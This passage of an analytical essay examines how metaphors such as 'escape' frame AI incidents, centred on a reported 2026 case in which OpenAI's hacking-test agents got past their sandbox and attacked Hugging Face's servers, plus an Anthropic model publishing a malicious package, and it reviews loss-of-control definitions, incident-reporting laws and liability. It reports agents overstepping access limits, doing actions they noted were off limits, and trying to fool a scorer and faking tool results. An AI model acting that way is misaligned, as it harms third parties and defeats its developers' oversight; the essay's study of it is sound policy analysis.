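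- A few milligrams of spores can leave through a vent without anyone noticing, whereas a large model's weights are bulky enough to show up on a network that someone is watching.
- Copies of weights are normally identical. Cottam and colleagues could reconstruct the virus's route because it had changed slightly on the way. With an exact copy of a file, investigators would have to rely on logs, which an intruder may have deleted.
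- Changes in a virus are random, and most don't help it. People who get hold of a model can retrain it for a particular purpose within days.

The comparison is also misleading because a pathogen has to get out of the laboratory to harm people outside, while a model can harm them without its weights getting out. A developer could guard its weights as carefully as a level 4 laboratory guards Ebola and still not prevent an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

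## How comparisons with robots, pathogens and leaked code guide policy

In 2016 a robot left a test site in the Russian city of Perm, where its maker, Promobot, was testing whether it could move around without an operator. According to the company's statement, which the blog Laughing Squid published in translation, an engineer opened the gates on his way to work and forgot to close them. The robot detected no obstacle, rolled out and got about fifty metres before its battery ran out in the road. Staff noticed it was gone after about 40 minutes. "Everything stopped," the company's co-founder told Digital Trends, in *Russian robot escapes from lab, disrupts traffic, causes chaos in the streets*. Someone called the police, and a man moved the robot out of the way.

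iHLS reported that many people suspected a publicity stunt because the company posted a video so quickly. Zipkin, in *Brain Break*, also mentioned the possibility of a hoax. These reports don't settle whether the escape was staged. Journalists still gave the robot a motive, as in Gizmodo's *Robot Captured After Escaping Lab in Mad Dash for Freedom*. If the company's account is true, the robot had no such motive and was more like a cow that wanders through a gap in the hedge while grazing.

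### Where the robot picture fails

People who hear that a machine has escaped tend to imagine something like a prisoner, with one body in one place, that wants to leave and can be caught or unplugged. Promobot's robot fits this picture quite well, except that it didn't want to leave, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 hardly fit it.

About 700 instances took part, so catching one would have achieved nothing. The instances ran at OpenAI while their commands took effect on Hugging Face's servers, so they weren't in one place. Being outside containment was useful to them but was not their goal.

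The most accurate part of the robot comparison is the idea that someone can unplug the machine. OpenAI supplied the computers and could stop the agents whenever it chose, provided it knew what they were doing. Hugging Face couldn't, because it didn't control those computers.

The table sets this kind of attack beside the three usual comparisons.

| | Robot or prisoner | Pathogen | Leaked code | Agent attacking from its developer's servers |
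|---|---|---|---|---|
| What gets out | One body | Some of the organisms | A copy of a file | Commands, and the access they gain |
| Does the original stay? | No | Usually | Yes | Yes, the model never moves |
| Can its keeper recall it? | Yes, by catching it | No, though an outbreak may end | No | The developer can stop the agents, but can't take back what they did |
| Does intention matter? | For a prisoner, yes | No | Only that of the person who copied it | Mainly for predicting what it will do next |
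| Who seems to be at fault? | The prisoner, then the guard | The laboratory | The thief, or a careless employee | People disagree |
| Safeguard it suggests | A shutdown switch | Layers of containment | Security for the weights | Narrow access and checks on outgoing traffic |

### One safeguard from each picture

Tom's Guide's *AI gone wild* lists "kill switches" among the protections on ordinary AI products. It describes them as fail-safes that cut off a model's network access or suspend its session when its behaviour looks abnormal.

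OpenAI could stop its agents, but that ability helped only if someone saw a reason to use it. The staff who dealt with the alarm in June let the run continue. Their mistake was understandable, because agents are supposed to run suspicious commands in a hacking test, and an automatic detector would have the same difficulty.

A switch also doesn't remove what the agents leave behind, such as the signing key that later agents found on OpenAI's package service. Cutting off that access requires replacing the key.

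**Layered containment.** Layers like those in a laboratory, or in Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, would probably have helped more than a switch in July, because a stronger barrier at any point between the sandbox and the internet might have stopped the agents. The laboratory comparison also suggests tightening containment when the danger is greater, as biologists do when they move to a stricter laboratory to work with an especially dangerous strain. OpenAI didn't do this, even though it had weakened the models' safeguards for the test, which was a reason to make the sandbox stronger than usual.

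The comparison with pathogens stops being useful once an agent is deployed. A laboratory keeps the Ebola virus inside the building, but a company sells an agent so that customers can connect it to their email, their files and other people's websites. A barrier around the agent is not enough if the agent has permission to visit a site and then breaks into it. Layers of containment may still help, but they have to distinguish permitted from forbidden actions on the same connection, which is much harder than keeping everything in.

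Security for a model's weights follows from the comparison with leaked code, and it matters a great deal if someone tries to steal the model. It would have made no difference to Hugging Face in July, because the attack didn't depend on moving any weights.

Another habit from the same field did help. When a password leaks, security staff assume that strangers have it, so they replace it without waiting to find out who those strangers are. Hugging Face replaced its stolen credentials before it knew who was behind the attack.

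Security researchers also tend to publish the flaws they find so that others can repair them. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a review of AI metaphors by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, warns that this may not work as well for AI. Openness about software flaws has traditionally favoured defenders, but some AI abilities exploit weaknesses in society, such as people's readiness to believe a persuasive message, and these are much harder to patch. The flaws in OpenAI's package service were ordinary software flaws that its supplier could fix.

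A fourth comparison, with an employee who breaks into another company's computers from his desk at work, seems to suit the July attack better than any of these. Nobody would say that he had escaped. His manager would ask which accounts he had been able to use, why nobody noticed the outgoing traffic, and whether anyone had warned the other company, rather than put a better lock on the front door. The same questions at OpenAI would concern the shared login that let agents leave files for one another and the package service that fetched outside pages for them.

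The comparison with an employee has faults too. An agent might make 1,200 copies of itself overnight, which an employee can't do. The threat of dismissal may also restrain an employee, but it would be rash to rely on that with an agent.

### How a comparison becomes a rule

Maas collected 55 ways of describing AI and noted what each tends to make policymakers notice. Calling AI a robot draws attention to physical harm and liability, while calling it software draws attention to bugs. "Organism" leads people to ask how its behaviour develops, and "autonomous system" raises the worry that nobody will be accountable for what it does. He doesn't think any of these descriptions is simply wrong, only that some suit a given purpose better than others. The danger is that people settle on one without noticing they had a choice.

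Comparisons matter particularly in law, because lawyers often deal with a new technology by extending the rules for an old one. Maas notes that different writers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, soldiers, child soldiers and animals used in war, and that each comparison has different consequences for whether the weapons are legal. He also describes how treating the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of war alongside land, sea, air and space, helped lead the US military to create a separate Cyber Command.

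These examples are persuasive, but they are case histories, so it is hard to tell how much the metaphor contributed. The military might have set up a cyber command whatever it called the internet. Psychologists have tried to isolate a metaphor's effect by changing only the wording.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city. Half the students read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and the other half that it was a virus infecting it. The crime figures were the same in both versions. The students then wrote what the city should do. Among those who read about a beast, 74% mainly proposed enforcement, such as more police or jails, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. The rest of the virus group preferred reforms such as better schools.

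In a second experiment the two versions differed by a single word, and the figures were 71% for "beast" and 54% for "virus". Only 3% of participants in the first experiment and 7% in the second picked out the metaphor as an important influence, and most pointed to the statistics.

The position of the metaphor seemed to matter. In two later experiments, participants chose which issue they would investigate. When the metaphor opened the report, 40% of the beast group chose the police or the prisons, compared with 22% of the virus group. When it came at the end, the groups did not differ significantly. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor shapes how people take in what they read next, which would make a misleading metaphor most harmful in a headline.

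Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, then failed to find the effect in four experiments. They used the one-word version and added one without a metaphor, "Crime is a problem". They also wrote texts without phrases such as "defense systems have weakened", because such phrases might have kept the beast or the virus in readers' minds. In the first two experiments, they asked participants for their preferences before and after they read the text. Those participants moved towards enforcement after reading about crime, whichever version they got.

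The first three experiments had about 250 participants each. The researchers calculated that a sample of that size had only a 27 or 28% chance of detecting a small effect, so they ran a fourth experiment with 1,026 people. Again, the metaphor made no difference.

The dispute then shifted to how neighbourhood watch schemes should be classified. Participants in these experiments had ranked five policies, and the researchers had counted neighbourhood watch as enforcement because people rated it that way in 2011. In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) reported that new raters placed it closer to reform. With the policy reclassified, the effect reappeared in Steen and colleagues' largest experiment, at about 5 percentage points, and was about the same size in a new experiment by Thibodeau and Boroditsky.

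That result is fragile, because under the old classification the combined data showed the opposite, that the virus metaphor made people slightly more supportive of enforcement. Thibodeau and Boroditsky had ratings to justify the change, but they sensibly ran another test without the troublesome option. They asked 521 people to choose between more street patrols and better schools, and 61.0% of the beast group chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of the virus group.

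The gap of 7.6 points is less than half the original 18. In 2011, Thibodeau and Boroditsky wrote that a metaphor could affect people's opinions more than their political party did. In the 2015 test, Republicans and Democrats were about 22 points apart. FORRT's *Metaphors We Think With*, an entry in a register of repeated studies, lists one successful German-language replication from 2016.

Metaphors probably change some people's preferences, but only by a few points and not in every experiment. That could matter in a close vote, but the effect is much too small to support the idea that whoever chooses the metaphor for AI will decide the policy.

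### Whether human-like wording changes views of AI

In a more recent experiment, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested language that attributes human abilities to AI. They edited published articles about language models or recommendation systems into two versions with the same content. One version stated that nobody fully understood how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

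The analysis covered 815 people in the United States, who answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages. The questions included whether people might lose control of AI, and whether the user, the developer or the AI itself was most responsible for a given harm. Hou and colleagues' statistical analysis suggested that the wording had little or no immediate effect on the answers.

Another group read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, and their views did change substantially. They also began to describe AI in more human terms. So one reading session can change people's minds, but here the alarming claims changed them, and the choice of verb in a neutral article had very little effect.

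Hou and colleagues point out that the effect of such wording might build up over months of reading. Their articles were also neutral, whereas news of an escape is alarming in itself. For a closer test, researchers could give people the same account of the July attack under different headlines, one saying that the agents "escaped" and another that they "gained unauthorised access". They could then ask whether readers thought the model had copied itself, the mistake that the word "escaped" seems most likely to cause.

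### Whether to say "escaped"

One of the two main complaints about the word "escape" is that it suggests that the model has a will. Critics make a similar complaint about "hallucination", the usual term for a model's confident errors, because it implies that the model perceives things. Inie, Zukerman and Bender distinguish eight kinds of wording that liken AI to humans and give advice on avoiding them (cited in the blog Making Science Public, 2025).

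The other complaint is that the word "escaped" excuses the developer. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that companies could evade blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent". In its example, a self-driving car causes an accident, and people who talk about the car's poor judgement may forget the company that built it.

This fear is reasonable, but the experiments give it only limited support. Hou and colleagues found that human-like wording did not substantially change how people ranked responsibility. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants held developers causally responsible even when they thought the AI had played the leading part. Adding a developer to the story reduced the role participants assigned to the human user in the harm, but hardly changed their view of the AI.

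Still, any blame that people put on a program must eventually fall on someone else. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) asked mock jurors to divide the fault for a harm, then to divide it again without the AI system as an option. Three of them first gave 10% to the victim, 40% to the company that deployed the system, 35% to the user and 15% to the system itself. If the company inherited the system's whole share, it would have 55%. The study calls any part of the 15% that goes to the user or the victim instead "blame leakage". A company that encourages people to blame its agent might therefore benefit even if they still blame the company too.

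The first argument for keeping the word "escape" is its long use in computer security. A special term for AI would hide that this is a familiar kind of failure with some familiar remedies. The word also conveys danger, which readers sometimes need, whereas "the agent exceeded its permitted network access" could describe a trivial fault.

Attempts to calm readers can also mislead them. Tom's Guide explains that an agent "gone rogue" has neither become conscious nor rebelled, and compares it to a navigation app that sends a driver through a playground because that is the shortest way. The comparison fits an agent that pursues its task too single-mindedly, but it leaves out that many of OpenAI's agents, roughly speaking, noted that something was off limits and did it anyway. The article adds that such incidents usually happen inside controlled test environments, but this one involved Hugging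 Face's servers, which were not part of the test.

The complaint that "escaped" implies a will seems the stronger of the two. The word invites readers to imagine a prisoner, though a writer can prevent this fairly easily by saying what got out and where the model was at the time. The complaint about excuses fits "went rogue" better than "escaped". Something can only escape if somebody was supposed to keep it in, so when a tiger escapes, people ask how the zoo let it happen. Digital Trends used "escapes" in its headline about Promobot's robot and still blamed the engineer who left the gate open.

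Dropping the word wouldn't guarantee that anyone gets the blame, either. Someone could write "The sandbox was misconfigured," which doesn't imply that the model has a will, and still leave out who configured it.

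## Escape, loss of control and responsibility in law and official reports

Legislators and official panels usually write about "loss of control" rather than escape. The term now appears in California's AI law, the EU's guidance for AI companies and some companies' own safety policies. According to Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook*, policymakers have to act without a shared understanding of what the term means.

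### The official definitions

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess the risks of their most advanced models. They can comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter*, which covers severe risks, defines loss of control as the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

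The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a panel of experts led by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control more narrowly, as scenarios in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and people could regain control only at extreme cost or not at all.

Suppose a company can no longer steer a model but can still switch it off. Under the Code, it has lost one of three abilities, which probably counts as loss of control. Under the report, it hasn't lost control, because it can easily switch the model off. The report's definition also requires that the model be outside "anyone's" control, so it doesn't cover a stolen copy that the thieves control and the developer doesn't.

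The 2025 edition ended differently, with "no clear path to regaining control". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes that version, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses nearly the same words. The two wordings cover different cases. If engineers take an hour to find an easy way to stop a runaway system, they have no clear path during that hour, but regaining control is not costly. If they already know that cutting the power to a whole country would stop it, the path is clear but extremely costly.

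Safety engineers use "loss of control" much more broadly. Barrett and colleagues borrow a method from safety-critical industries in which people have lost control of a system once it operates outside the safety limits they set for it. Under this definition, opening one blocked web page might count as a loss of control over an agent.

Neither official definition requires anything to leave a boundary. The Code lists self-replication as one possible source of the risk, but it also lists deception and resistance to new goals, which a model could engage in without leaving a boundary. The Code uses a separate term, "(self-)exfiltration of model weights", for the escape of a model's files. This term covers unauthorised access as well as copying, whether by a thief or by the model itself.

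### Escape with and without loss of control

Escape and loss of control can therefore occur together or separately. The table uses the 2026 report's definition of loss of control.

| | People keep or regain control | People lose control |
|---|---|---|
| Something escapes | The OpenAI agent that queried another company's chatbot in September | Copies of a model that keep spreading across strangers' devices (hypothetical) |
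| Nothing escapes | An agent that deletes the wrong files in a folder it had permission to change | A payment system that nobody can run without its AI any more (hypothetical) |

The September run belongs in the first cell because a person halted it, though that took more than two hours. The July attack on Hugging Face also belongs there, since OpenAI could stop its agents once it knew what they were doing, but it didn't know for more than a week. Someone applying the Code instead could fairly argue that a company can't *reliably* shut down an attacker if it doesn't notice the attack.

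No publicly reported case fits the top right-hand cell.

The payment system is an example of what *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) calls accidental loss of control. People may depend on AI for so long that they lose the skills to do without it, or can't agree to switch it off. Groups of AI systems may also interact too fast for anyone to step in. In these cases the systems stay where their owners put them, and none has to be working against anyone. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. Circuit breakers seem right for systems that act too fast but less useful against dependence, because people still can't pay for anything if the breaker stops the payment system.

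The agent that deletes the wrong files has not escaped, and its owner can still switch it off, even though it may do more damage than the one that asked a chatbot for the capital of France.

### Whose control, and at what level

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that people who write about losing control rarely define control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Their definition deliberately leaves out control *over* an AI system, because influence over other things isn't enough to get people what they want. They give the example of a farmer who can't cook and so stays hungry after a great harvest.

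On their account, being in control has four requirements:

- People have to be able to set goals and to change them later.
- They need a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening.
- They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way.
- The goals of the parts have to fit the goals of the whole.

OpenAI could intervene throughout July, but the loop broke down at the earlier steps of sensing and deciding. OpenAI's staff misread the alarm in June and the agents' notes in early July. The last requirement was also not met, because OpenAI wanted to measure what its models could do, while the agents were trying to satisfy a scorer.

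Chin and colleagues also argue that control is relative to who has it and at what level. A report that "control was lost" leaves out who lost it and how much they lost. On the morning of 12 July, Hugging Face had lost control of several clusters of its own servers. OpenAI had lost control of a test, and a week later it lost control of a research cluster, but it kept control of the company throughout.

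The drawback of this definition is that it is broad. Chin and colleagues accept that AI far below superintelligence can cost people some control in this sense, and that this has long been possible. For example, a commuter whose navigation app keeps making her late for work has arguably lost a little control. The definition is good for describing an incident, but it is a poor threshold for a law because companies would have to report nearly everything.

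### Which incidents California and New York require companies to report

California's legislators went to the other extreme. Since January 2026, the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) has obliged developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. There are four kinds:

1. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changing or copying them out, that results in death or bodily injury.
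2. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" that comes true. The threshold for such a risk is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In that incident a model must have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.
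3. Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

The law defines many terms, but not loss of control. Read literally, its first category wouldn't cover a model that copied its own weights to a stranger's server if nobody got hurt. Unless a catastrophe resulted, the developer would have to report the incident only if the model had used deception and the other conditions of the fourth category were met. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill narrowed some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm".

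New York narrowed its RAISE Act in a similar way. According to Mondaq, the original text would have required companies to report unauthorised access to weights, or a model's "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", when the event suggested that the model could cause critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The replacement, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same four categories as California's law, almost word for word. New York gives companies less time to report an incident. They have 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the amendment in March 2026 and it takes effect in January 2027, so it couldn't have applied to the July attack.

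### Whether OpenAI had to report the attack

Within weeks, two lawyers, Arnold and Llerena (2026), assessed whether the attack met California's definition. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* quickly dismisses the first three categories, because nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited, and then examines the fourth in detail.

They think the agents may have used deception, since they tried to pass their developer's test with stolen information after getting round its restrictions. But the agents may only have used every means they had, and in July nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether they had tried to hide what they did. METR later found that agents looked for ways to fool the scorer, and faked some tool results in small experiments, which slightly strengthens the case for deception. A test scorer isn't obviously part of a company's "controls or monitoring",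 though.

The law's exception for evaluations probably doesn't help OpenAI, because it covers only the fourth category, and only tests meant to elicit the behaviour in that category. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking against one target, and Arnold and Llerena see no sign that it was designed to elicit deception or an attack on a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* is therefore too broad in reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

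The hardest condition to meet is increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider the attack too remote from mass injury or a billion dollars of damage, and note that most improvements in a model's abilities raise such risks somewhat. But the statute lists unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of a developer's control among the ways a catastrophe might happen, and OpenAI's agents did both. The attack was far too small to be a catastrophe itself, and lawyers could dispute whether it "demonstrates" a larger risk.

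Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites Politico for the same conclusion. OpenAI therefore probably had no duty to report the hack, although Snow spoke before OpenAI and METR had published their detailed accounts.

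A duty to report might not have achieved much anyway. SB 53 requires a report to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of the incident and whether it involved internal use of a model. The law exempts these reports from public-records requests and doesn't require the company to tell the victim. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, the day after it matched the stolen credentials to Hugging Face and well within the law's 15-day deadline.

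Arnold and Llerena argue that companies should report unexpected events and security failures before anyone is harmed. They think loss of control or deception should be enough to trigger a report but should not be required, because both are so hard to prove. They warn that companies might assess risks less carefully if they must report whatever they find, and suggest minimum standards for risk assessments to prevent this.

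In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. One expert told Fortune (2026) that tougher rules might also slow OpenAI's competitors.

### How the two companies described what happened

OpenAI's first statement attributed the attack to a combination of its models, "including GPT-5.6 Sol and an even more capable pre-release model". OpenAI concluded, as quoted by KQED, that the incident "points to the need to further strengthen our model's alignment", along with protections and monitoring during tests. It put the models first in both its account of the attack and its list of fixes. But it also disclosed that it had itself switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks.

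In its July report, Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with a contractor and denied that Claude had deliberately tried to escape. This account was more candid about who had left the connection open. It also suited Anthropic commercially, because a badly configured test is easy to fix and gives customers no reason to worry about Claude. By the end of August, Anthropic had also named the model's motivated reasoning as a cause.

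To protect its model's reputation, a developer may prefer to blame its procedures or a contractor rather than say that "the model escaped."

A model can't pay damages, so blaming it in a lawsuit would leave the victim with a claim against some person or company, or against nobody. A California law in force since January 2026 makes it less likely that the victim will have nobody to sue. Under this law, a company that developed or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what happened, and for that argument the details in an account of the incident matter more than whether it says the model "escaped". The incident sounds hard to foresee if the account describes a very capable model combining unknown flaws, but not if it describes a hacking test whose only way out was a program with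 its own internet connection.

Criminal law fits this incident poorly. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told KQED that if a foreign state had deliberately done the same thing to a company, people would likely call it cyber-espionage and a crime under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But that crime generally requires someone to have intended the unauthorised access, and nothing published suggests that anyone at OpenAI did.

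### Strict liability for AI that escapes

The mill owners in *Rylands v Fletcher* had to pay for the flooded mine although they hadn't been careless themselves. Lawyers call this strict liability, and some would like to apply it to AI. In a 2024 article on tort law and catastrophic risk, the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts treat training and deploying some advanced AI systems as an "abnormally dangerous activity", which would make the developer pay for the resulting harm however careful it had been. This category is the American counterpart of the *Rylands* rule, and its standard example is blasting with explosives.

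Strict liability removes the need to prove that a developer was careless, which is difficult when the evidence is inside the company and there is no settled standard for careful AI development. It also gives the developer a reason to take precautions that no outsider would know to demand, including not running a test. Weil would add punitive damages for harms that come close to catastrophe, because no company could afford to pay for a real one.

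The July attack shows a difficulty with strict liability. Before imposing it, American courts generally ask whether an activity is uncommon and whether it stays highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. Testing an unreleased model's hacking ability with the filters off is uncommon. But if critics of OpenAI's sandbox are right that a better one would have contained the model, reasonable care would have prevented the attack, and Hugging Face could rely on ordinary negligence instead.

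It is also unclear what escaped. As far as anyone has reported, the weights stayed on OpenAI's servers. A judge might therefore say, as in the case of the tyre fitter's fire, that the owner had not brought in the thing that escaped.

Liability also depends on the kind of loss. In a 1966 English case, *Weller v Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute*, auctioneers sued after an outbreak closed cattle markets, claiming that the virus had come from the institute. They lost because the virus had damaged farmers' cattle, while the auctioneers had lost only business. Hugging Face's losses, such as staff time and exposed data, look more like the auctioneers' than the farmers'. A strict liability rule for AI would have to cover such losses expressly to reach most of the harm agents have caused so far.

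Economists object more generally that a developer that pays for all the harm from a model, but collects only part of the benefit, may hold back models that would have done more good than harm. The rule would be especially hard on anyone who publishes weights and cannot supervise the people who use them. Weil's supporters could answer that this is the right result if the model is dangerous enough, but a court would then have to decide how dangerous is enough.

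Perhaps the most practical problem is that a victim has to know whom to sue. Hugging Face didn't at first, and two of the organisations that Claude broke into learned of the break-ins only because Anthropic searched its old test runs. If companies had to pay damages for every incident they found, they would have less reason to search. Strict liability would therefore need to come with a duty to report. The EU's Code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, apparently because of a similar worry.

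### What to write instead of "escaped"

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents that is partly written by AI. One entry, *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security*, reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot "autonomously escaped controlled testing environments". The entry carries a notice that the text doesn't represent the OECD's official views. It doesn't make clear that OpenAI's agents had to find flaws to get online, while Anthropic's machines were already connected to the internet.

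The EU's Code requires much more. Companies that sign it agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, and to describe the chain of events, the harm and the response. They also agree to submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, analysing the causes and any safeguards that failed. Arnold and Llerena would ask how hard the sandbox was to escape, how much effort it took to regain control and whether any of the harm is continuing. Some of their questions come from the AI researcher Stephen Casper.

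Most of this fits under four headings. Here is how two of the summer's incidents might look.

| | OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Claude Mythos 5's software package |
|---|---|---|
| What got out | Commands, and the access they gained. OpenAI has reported no copying of weights | A malicious package, and later commands to a security company's database |
| Past which boundary | The sandbox's network limits, OpenAI's internal network and Hugging Face's access controls | A ban on internet access that Anthropic intended but nobody had enforced, then the security company's access controls |
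| By whose doing | OpenAI switched off filters and gave the sandbox a route out through Artifactory. The agents found the flaws and attacked without being told to | Anthropic and Irregular left the connection open and told the model it was in a simulation. The model wrote and published the package |
| Whether people regained control | Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, and OpenAI began stopping runs within hours of an alert on 19 July. Nobody can recall the copied data | PyPI removed the package, but 15 systems had already run it |

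Companies have the most reason to shorten the third row. It should name both the people and the agents, since omitting either changes the account of what happened. The last row has to distinguish the agents from the data they took, because OpenAI could stop every run and still not get Hugging Face's data back.

The entry about weights in the first row is a weaker claim than "no weights left OpenAI", which OpenAI has not stated. A form with a separate question about weights would make a company write one of those two statements or admit that it doesn't know. The Code already allows for the last answer, since a company that lacks some of the information when it reports has to record what is missing.
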